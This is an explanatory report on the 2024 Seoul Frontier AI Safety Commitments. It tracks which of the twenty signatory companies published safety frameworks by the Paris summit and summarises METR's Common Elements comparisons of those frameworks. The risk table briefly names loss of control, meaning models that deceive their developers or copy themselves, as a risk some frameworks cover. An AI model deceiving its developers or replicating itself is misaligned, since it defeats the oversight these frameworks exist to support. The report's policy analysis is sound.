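# METR's record of which Seoul AI summit signatories published safety frameworks

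## What the companies promised in Seoul, and METR's part in it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about how AI companies will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit such risks, by the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

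METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, keeps a public list of the frameworks and compares their contents. Whether the companies kept their promise depends largely on those documents, but also on exactly what the companies agreed to.

The UK Government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists ten North American companies among the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. On 7 February 2025 the UK Government added more companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex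 (2025) identified them that day as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. A missed deadline counts for less against these four, because they joined only three days before the summit opened, while the first sixteen had almost nine months.

### The publication clause

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies first promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with eight numbered paragraphs. They also promise to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" in a safety framework focused on severe risks, to be published by the summit in France. These promises provide three tests of whether a company did what it said it would.

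1. The company had published a framework by the Paris deadline, the opening of the summit on 10 February 2025.
2. The framework focuses on severe risks.
3. The framework demonstrates how the company meets the commitments in the eight paragraphs.

The first test only requires checking a date. The second takes some judgement, because the text does not define "severe". The frameworks that already existed in May 2024 give a fair idea of what the drafters meant. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), those frameworks dealt with models that could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, replicate without human help, or automate AI research. A general statement of principles on privacy, fairness and responsible use would not pass.

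The third test is the hardest to apply, partly because of the wording. "Have achieved" suggests evidence of things already done. The UK Government's press release described something looser, a document on how companies "will measure" risks and what they will do to stay within their thresholds. Much of the text fits the looser reading, since companies can set out a threshold or explain a process on paper. But other undertakings concern conduct, such as assessing each model before release, and a framework can describe that conduct without proving that it took place.

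Because the science is still developing, the text also allows a company's approach to the commitments to evolve, provided that the company announces the change and its reasons in public updates. A company that does this can rewrite or even weaken its framework and still keep to the letter of the commitments. The clause covers changes of approach and does not mention postponing publication.

The other is the definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The commitments apply only to such models, so a signatory whose models trail well behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess. It would have more trouble arguing that it need not publish a safety framework, because the publication clause binds the listed organisations by name, whatever models they have.

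### Paragraphs I to VIII

The eight paragraphs fall under three outcomes: companies manage risks effectively (I to V), they are accountable for doing so (VI), and their approach is appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

Paragraph I requires companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it. They also assess the risks before and during training "as appropriate", which leaves these earlier checks largely to their discretion. Companies consider what the model can do, the setting in which it will run, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

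The other commitments depend on paragraph II, under which each company sets out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting the model from theft. The company then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is to doing so. The company should take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate. It should also explain how it arrived at them and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk. Readers can check any published framework for the explanation and the examples.

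Companies may choose what kind of threshold to use, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed it. The leading developers had already settled on capability thresholds, which describe levels of model ability at which a company says it must have stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to build a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how bad a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the month after the summit, found that companies did not appear to have clear risk thresholds, and that it was unclear whether their capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. This concern is reasonable, because a capability threshold marks the point at which a company must act but does not show how much danger remains afterward.

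Capability thresholds also depend on good testing. If evaluators fail to bring out everything a model can do, the model may seem to be below a threshold it has crossed. Bringing out a model's full abilities is called capability elicitation, and the Seoul text has no provision on it. Companies could also choose their own thresholds, which made the companies hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) described thresholds that are often "incomparable or unauditable", so a company can defend its own pace of release while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its rivals.

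Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will find and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Paragraph IV has the strongest language. Companies set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they continue to develop and deploy it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below it. A framework that puts this into practice needs a halting condition, a stated circumstance in which the company will stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the paragraph a strong pre-commitment that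 places preventing emergencies above commercial pressure to deploy. That is an accurate reading of the text, but the company also sets the threshold, tests the model and judges how much risk remains, and at each of these steps it can avoid reaching the point where it would have to stop.

In paragraphs V and VI, which are less specific, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work.

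In paragraph VII, the companies promise to tell the public how they are implementing paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they hold back with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the announcement, noted the limits on disclosure at the time. Both exceptions make some sense, since a detailed account of a model's weak points could help an attacker. But the company decides when they apply, so when a framework lacks some detail, an outside reader can't tell whether the company legitimately withheld it or never worked it out. The exceptions don't cover publication of the framework itself, because that promise is in a clause separate from the numbered paragraphs,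 which has no exceptions of its own.

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could answer that outsiders play no part and still comply.

That is the closest the text comes to enforcement. It provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. In the press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. An earlier voluntary agreement had already given some reason for caution. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from the previous month that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before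 release had not yet done so. When the magazine asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Where the idea of a framework came from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023 when it became a separate nonprofit, according to METR's *Updates*.

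METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the kind of document that the companies later promised in Seoul. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, posted on 26 September 2023, describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would have five parts: limits on capability, protections, evaluations that catch early warning signs, a response if a model passes the limits, and accountability.

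The post gives the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a biological weapon. Its developer would need restrictions reliable enough that no user could get such help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the weights. The developer would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company, until it had those restrictions. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until the security was strong enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments" and finds them at the core of the companies' frameworks.

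Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first framework of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates it to 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted its own account, though Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and helping to develop the policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level brings stricter requirements, and Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not meet them in time.

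OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. So three of the sixteen signatories already had a framework when they agreed to write one, and the press release allowed for this with the words "where they have not done so already". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says that the commitments were inspired by those three documents. The commitments also clearly resemble the 2023 proposal. METR's limits reappear in paragraph II, its protections in III, its response in IV and its accountability in VI to VIII. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the deal as a promise to make responsible scaling policies. It also noted that the text leaves open where the thresholds should be, and warned that people might not notice if a company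 produced a basically meaningless policy.

In one respect the companies promised more than METR had asked of them. The 2023 proposal makes an exception for a developer that faces reckless competitors. Once it has exhausted other means, including intensive lobbying for regulation, such a developer might in some scenarios continue, provided it openly declares that its work is no longer safe. Paragraph IV has no such exception. METR never presented the policies as sufficient. It wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risks and did not intend them to replace regulation.

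### METR as record-keeper

METR published its list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, online on 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened. The page links to each published framework and has also named the signatories without one. By December 2025, it listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. METR also publishes the Common Elements reports, which compare the frameworks' contents. The first came out in August 2024, and METR has updated it three times, most recently in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

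No government gave METR this job, and METR does not present itself as an inspector. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, which it had tested early on under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. A later version of the page, *Published company policies*, states that inclusion in the list "should not be considered an endorsement" of a document's contents. METR hopes that easy access to the documents will lead to comparison and critique.

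Still, METR is not a disinterested party. It proposed the idea of safety frameworks, and its founder, Beth Barnes, praised the commitments in the British government's press release announcing them. It has written example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and it offers to advise developers that are considering a policy. Its president, Chris Painter, has helped shape the industry's frameworks, according to METR. The signatories OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but its supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute.

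Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies. It also reports that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to the effective altruism movement. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well placed to evaluate models.

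METR invented this kind of framework and has some interest in seeing it succeed, which might incline it to read a thin document generously. There is little room for bias in recording whether a framework exists, since anyone can follow a link and check. There is more room when METR judges whether a document counts as a framework at all, or whether a given passage amounts to, say, a halting condition. But METR has also published the names of the signatories that produced nothing, including companies it might one day hope to advise.

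## Who published a framework by the Paris summit, and who has since

For most of the twenty signatories, it is easy to look up whether the company had published a framework by 10 February 2025. A few are harder to classify because xAI had only a draft, IBM and Samsung published documents of a different kind, and the evidence for NVIDIA's date is loose. The share of signatories that had published ranges from half to three quarters, depending on how these companies are treated and whether the four late joiners are counted.

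### The roster and the date

METR counts all twenty signatories, including the four that joined late. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, assessed only the original sixteen in February 2025, according to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Either count is defensible.

The Seoul text gives the deadline as a summit rather than a date. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued as the Seoul summit closed, said that developers would publish "ahead of the AI Action Summit". The Midas Project took this to mean 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, as did the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Read strictly, "ahead of" would make 9 February the last day. The difference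 matters for xAI, whose draft is dated 10 February, and perhaps for Amazon.

### Finding and dating the documents

METR's list records which companies published a framework, but the companies' own documents are better evidence of when they did. The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) dates the first version to 8 February 2025. Amazon's framework has no date at the start, but its file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests edits made between 7 and 9 February. Cohere's file name contains "february-2025" but no day.

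Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a copy of METR's list from March 2026, which gives three more dates: December 2023 for OpenAI, May 2024 for Google DeepMind (the Google laboratory that wrote the company's framework) and 3 February 2025 for Meta. The list also gives 8 February for Microsoft, which matches Microsoft's own log and is some reason to trust the other dates.

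The remaining dates have to be inferred from METR's list, which appears to be in order of publication, since every known date fits the sequence. If so, Magic and Naver published after Google DeepMind and before Meta, while G42 and Cohere published between Meta and Microsoft. NVIDIA comes last, after xAI, but it is certain only that its framework existed by March 2025, when METR included it in that month's Common Elements report.

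| Signatory | Document | First published | Status at the Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Met |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Met |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Met |
| Magic (joined February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | Between May 2024 and 3 February 2025 (inferred) | Met |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between May 2024 and 3 February 2025 (inferred) | Met |
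| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Met |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 3–8 February 2025 (inferred) | Met |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 3–8 February 2025 (inferred) | Met |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Met |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 (inferred) | Probably met |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft 10 February 2025; full version by 20 August 2025 | Draft only |
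| NVIDIA (joined February 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Uncertain |
| IBM | AI Safety and Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Disputable: summary of existing practices |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Disputable: on-device AI only |
| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | – | Missed |
| Mistral AI | None by December 2025 | – | Missed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – | Missed |
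| Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | – | Missed |
| MiniMax (joined February 2025) | None by December 2025 | – | Missed, with three days' notice |
| 01.AI (joined February 2025) | None by December 2025 | – | Missed, with three days' notice |

Six of the original sixteen signatories (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) appear to have published their frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025. The Paris summit deadline probably explains why they published so close together. Microsoft says its framework stems from the Seoul commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with them.

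### The hard cases

METR sorts the signatories into those with a published policy and those without one, and discusses IBM and Samsung separately. It defines a qualifying policy as a framework "intended to evaluate and manage severe AI risks". IBM and Samsung both used the word "framework" in their documents' titles, but that alone does not meet the definition.

According to METR, IBM described its existing AI governance but issued no framework for severe risks. If that is right, IBM's document omits the main subject of the Seoul commitments. METR had been gentler in March 2025, when it wrote in a report footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can respond to a commitment without fulfilling it, but they show that METR used judgement in deciding what counts as a framework.

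Another reader might draw this line elsewhere. METR counts Cohere's framework, though METR itself says it concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Anyone who excludes IBM for leaving out severe risks has to explain why Cohere is included. One possible reason is that Cohere wrote specifically about its frontier models, while IBM described its general procedures. But that is a difference in the kind of document, not in the severity of the risks it covers. Amazon thanks METR in its framework for feedback during drafting, so METR was classifying a document it had commented on. This probably didn't affect the count, because Amazon's document is clearly a framework.

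Samsung's framework covers only on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or another appliance instead of in a data centre. Such models are usually much less capable than the leading ones, so Samsung could say that the framework covers the AI it actually makes. Still, it covers less than the company promised. METR records the framework but doesn't count it among the twelve, which seems fairest.

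xAI's earliest known draft has a file name dated 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. METR cites a later draft, with a file name dated 20 February, which on its own would suggest that xAI was ten days late. In the earlier file, xAI (2025) calls the document the "first draft iteration" of its framework. The later file keeps that description and nearly all of the text. One of the few changes lets the company's Grok models answer otherwise restricted requests when the information is already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

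So xAI had published a draft by the summit, assuming that it posted the file on the date in its name. Whether a draft is enough depends on what one expects of a published framework. The Seoul text does not exclude drafts, and outsiders could read and criticise this one. But it looks more like a plan to write a framework. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded all existing models and Grok 3, released a week later. Its thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them, and xAI said that it would set the real figures in a later version.

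xAI promised the update within three months. It let that date, 10 May 2025, go by without publishing a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. The version without the word "draft" bears the line "Last updated: August 20, 2025". In it xAI dropped the restriction to future models and replaced some of the placeholders with actual limits. By then the Paris summit was more than six months in the past.

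Four companies signed late, which left them little time before the Paris summit. Magic seems to have had its policy before it signed, so the short notice didn't matter. NVIDIA produced a framework within weeks, and even if it missed the summit, its late signing is a good excuse. MiniMax and 01.AI had the same excuse in February 2025, but METR still listed both without a framework ten months later, which is longer than the original sixteen companies had between signing and the summit.

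### The count

The twelve frameworks METR lists come from ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks against risk-management standards from other industries, also counts twelve. The share of signatories this represents depends on the rule used.

| Counting rule | Original sixteen | All twenty |
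|---|---|---|
| Every framework on METR's list in December 2025, whatever its date | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| The same, plus the documents from IBM and Samsung | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
| Published by 10 February 2025, xAI's draft included | 10 (63%) | 11 (55%) |
| Published by 10 February 2025, finished documents only | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) |

Amazon counts as on time in the last two rows, which leave out NVIDIA. The figures for the original sixteen signatories are a better measure of whether the promise was kept. Nine of the sixteen had a finished framework when the summit opened, and xAI had a draft.

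Even this count somewhat overstates the effect of the Seoul commitments, because three of the sixteen companies already had frameworks when they signed. About half of the other thirteen had published one by the deadline (seven if xAI's draft counts, six if it does not).

The signatories divide more sharply by geography than by anything else in the record. Ten of the twelve North American companies, all but IBM and Inflection, have a framework on METR's list, compared with two of the eight companies from elsewhere, Naver and G42. None of the three Chinese signatories is on it. METR, an American organisation, could conceivably overlook a document published only in Chinese, but it had named all three companies as missing, and any of them could have corrected the record by sending a link.

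No signatory that lacked a framework in March 2025 had published one by the end of the year. METR counted twelve frameworks in December, from the same twelve companies as in March, though several companies had revised their documents and xAI had replaced its draft.

### The six without a framework

Mistral AI is the most conspicuous of the six because it is the leading French developer and the deadline was a summit in Paris. Its business is building general-purpose models, so it can hardly argue that the commitments were not meant for it. The Midas Project named it, along with Meta and xAI, among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the commitments.

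Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Its signature allowed the British government to present the agreement as reaching China, so its missing framework matters beyond the company itself. MiniMax develops multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by Kai-Fu Lee. Both presumably knew when they signed that they would miss the deadline.

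The Technology Innovation Institute is a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that develops the Falcon models. G42, from the same city, published its framework in time, so local circumstances do not explain why the institute did not. Inflection AI had perhaps the best reason to think the commitment no longer concerned it, because Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and the company had turned from building a leading chatbot to serving business customers. But it already knew this when it signed two months later.

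METR's entries from December 2025 are the latest firm evidence on Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published or updated fuller frameworks. None of the six is on that list, but the institute was noting progress at leading developers, not surveying all the signatories. It is therefore unclear whether any of the six published a framework during 2026, and the December 2025 count should not be quoted as the position a year later.

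### From promise to legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made publication mandatory for some companies. The passage METR quotes requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. This goes further than the Seoul text because the company must also follow its framework. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most companies of that size already had a framework, and the law does not require one from a small start-up that ignored its Seoul promise.

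The California act influenced the frameworks of companies that had already published one. xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, whose file name is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the act took effect. The change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) attributes that year's revision to the California act, a similar New York law called the RAISE Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice. In 2025 Microsoft had said that it would discuss improvements every six months and make updates public "where appropriate". It now promises to discuss them at least every twelve months and to publish all material revisions within 30 days, the same intervals as in the California act.

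The European rules came earlier but require less public disclosure. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, issued in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter and offers a model with "systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for the most capable models, must write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. xAI signed that chapter, and in June 2026 it issued a version of its framework that uses terms from the Code (xAI, 2026).

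Signatories of the Code have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can share the full text with the AI Office alone. Mistral signed the Code in 2025, so it may by now have written a framework that METR cannot list because it is unpublished.

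## What METR's Common Elements reports found in the published frameworks

METR's Common Elements reports are the most convenient guide to what the published frameworks say, because they sort the companies' own words under shared headings. In December 2025, METR found all nine of the elements it looks for in six of the twelve frameworks, and four of the nine in Cohere's.

### How METR compares the frameworks

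METR defines each element and quotes the passages it found in each framework, usually with page numbers. Since March 2025 it has also listed which frameworks contain each element. METR does not grade quality, so a single sentence counts the same as several pages of procedure. For example, it lists both Anthropic and NVIDIA as having deployment mitigations. For Anthropic it quotes seven criteria that the company must satisfy before it considers a dangerous model safe to release, including tests by expert attackers and quick repair of any breach. For NVIDIA it quotes one sentence about limiting customers' freedom to retrain models without safeguards.

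METR calls its report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and warns that it may have overlooked relevant passages. It also notes that some companies may cover matters such as internal governance in separate documents. A company may therefore have a policy on a topic even if METR found nothing about it in the company's framework.

METR drew its elements from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these three had every element from the start. It then checked the other nine companies' frameworks for the same elements. A company could be marked as missing an element just because it organised its safety work differently.

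### The four editions

METR's first edition, issued on 29 August 2024, compared three frameworks under eight headings. It mentioned Magic's policy only in a footnote, as "another relevant policy", although METR later counted Magic among the twelve. The footnote shows that Magic had a policy at least five months before it signed the Seoul commitments.

The November 2024 edition kept the three frameworks and the eight headings. METR replaced its excerpts from Anthropic's policy with passages from a new version, which pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it requires. METR also dropped its August statement that language models gave no substantially better help with biological weapons than a search engine, and cited OpenAI's finding that two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached the company's "medium" risk level for biological threats.

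In March 2025 METR extended the comparison to twelve frameworks. It increased the number of headings from eight to nine by separating the conditions for halting deployment from those for halting development. This edition was the first to include tables showing which frameworks contain which elements.

The fourth edition, dated 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies and uses the newer versions of frameworks that had changed. Under each heading, METR also quotes matching passages from the EU's Code of Practice and, where it found any, from California's Senate Bill 53. It quotes nothing from the bill on halting development or on capability elicitation. METR's publications list, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no later edition.

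### The nine elements

Capability thresholds come first because most of the other elements depend on them. Magic's threshold for cyberattacks is unusually concrete. One sign of crossing it is that an expert attacker using the model can find new software flaws at a tenth of the previous cost.

Model weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to security levels from RAND, an American research institute. It recommends level 2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Level 2 is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals, and level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading cyber powers. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with a model once it is in use. Amazon's mitigations include filters that block or rewrite harmful prompts and answers.

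G42's framework, for example, includes both kinds of halting condition. It requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. Restricting deployment would not make up for inadequate security, because a thief can misuse a model that its developer has never released.

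Two elements, capability elicitation and the timing of evaluations, concern testing. OpenAI elicits capabilities by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Naver (2024) aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

Accountability covers who is responsible for carrying out the framework and how others can check that it is followed. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The last element is a plan for updating the framework. OpenAI says it will review its own at least once a year.

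| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Frameworks without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
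| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | – |
| Updating the framework | 12 | 12 | – |
| All nine elements | 5 | 6 | – |

Every company has promised to update its framework, which is easy to do. Elicitation and halting development are the rarest elements, and both are more demanding. Elicitation requires a company to make its model perform as dangerously as it can, and halting development interrupts its main business. The Seoul text doesn't require elicitation, so a company can leave it out without breaking a promise. The omission still matters for Magic and xAI, which have thresholds but, by METR's reading, no commitment to test in a way that would reliably reveal when a model has crossed them.

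METR writes in its December conclusion that "nearly every" policy describes capability thresholds. Only nine of the twelve do, so the phrase overstates how similar the frameworks are.

### Did the frameworks improve?

Across all twelve frameworks, METR marked 84 of a possible 108 elements as present in March and 89 in December. Much of the increase probably reflects a second reading of the same documents rather than progress by the companies.

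In March, METR credited Cohere with three elements: Cohere described its security controls, including strict limits on internal access to unreleased weights; it gave its Chief Scientist the final say on whether a product is ready for customers; and it said it would update its framework. In December, METR added deployment mitigations, based on a table on page 13 that lists blocklists, classifiers and human review for catching unsafe outputs.

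Cohere's score rose from three to four, but Cohere does not seem to have changed its framework between March and December. The passages that METR quoted in March reappear in December word for word, on the same pages. Cohere (2025) calls version 1.0 the "first published version", and METR was still quoting that line in December. METR may have missed the table the first time, or it may have decided that filters for unsafe outputs in general were enough to count.

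Cohere may have missed the Paris deadline, despite its place in METR's list. Cohere (2025) announced the framework in a post dated 11 February 2025, a day after the deadline. If the document first appeared that day, eight of the original sixteen signatories had a finished framework in time, not nine.

METR credits NVIDIA with two more elements than before, though its document also seems to be the same one. METR repeats its earlier NVIDIA excerpts unchanged and adds passages from pages 14 and 15. One describes teams with authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches, which is a fair basis for crediting accountability. The other mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which METR counts as a condition for halting development. That is generous, since NVIDIA doesn't state when a pause would be necessary.

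Meta's framework went from eight elements to nine when METR credited it with a schedule for evaluations, because it describes testing an early version of a model and testing further if the results warrant it. Here too, METR was still quoting the "first iteration" of the document. Meta's is the sixth framework with all nine elements, so the rise from five complete frameworks to six appears to come entirely from a change in how METR read the document.

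xAI was the only company whose marks changed because it had written a new document. METR assessed xAI's February draft in March and its August 2025 framework in December. xAI gained marks for accountability, for example by assigning responsibility for particular risks, and for including a condition for halting deployment. It lost the mark for timing. The draft said xAI intended to test future models before public release, but METR found no equivalent worth quoting in the new version. Overall, xAI rose from five elements to six.

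The tables can also fail to show a change in substance. In the OpenAI framework that METR quoted in March, only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigation could be deployed. In the later version METR quotes, an internal safety group can recommend better safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. METR marks the condition for halting deployment as present in both versions, even though OpenAI replaced a fixed limit with a decision by its leadership.

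### Which risks the companies cover

METR also lists the risks each framework covers. Its March table, regrouped here by risk, shows that most of the companies' frameworks cover much the same risks.

| Risk | Number of frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
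| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control, including models that deceive their developers or copy themselves | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 2 | OpenAI, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

Anthropic is missing from the row on cyberattacks because it treated them as a risk to investigate before setting a threshold. Cohere is missing too because it covers malware and insecure code but not large attacks on targets such as a power grid.

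The companies' shared concerns match those of the industry. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. It adds that methods for assessing autonomous behaviour are still evolving, which may be why fewer companies cover automated research and loss of control.

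By December, Google DeepMind had added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and METR no longer quoted a persuasion threshold from OpenAI. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological threats and models that copy themselves to a list of subjects for further research. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is too recent for METR's comparison.

Companies that name the same risk can set different thresholds for it. In the version of its framework that METR quoted in March, Anthropic compares a model's help with weapons to what an attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Amazon asks whether a model adds materially to publicly available research and tools. As that research and those tools improve, a model has to be more capable to cross Amazon's threshold, whereas Anthropic's baseline stays fixed. Meta's highest threshold has a similar weakness. It applies when a model would "uniquely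 enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might stay below it because a competitor's model already offers the same help.

Cohere's choice of risks is the hardest to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Cohere presents its framework as a response to "real-world risks" and the needs of its business customers. One of the risks it lists, child sexual exploitation, is certainly grave, and the others, including malware and illegal discrimination, are probably the ones a bank or hospital would ask about first. But a firm's models could also hurt people who aren't its customers, and the companies that signed in Seoul promised to address dangers to the public at large. NVIDIA also includes discrimination, but it lists cyberattacks and weapons too, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

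### Thresholds and halting conditions

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, according to METR. The promise in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments allows other kinds of threshold, so whether these companies have kept it depends on whether they set any of those.

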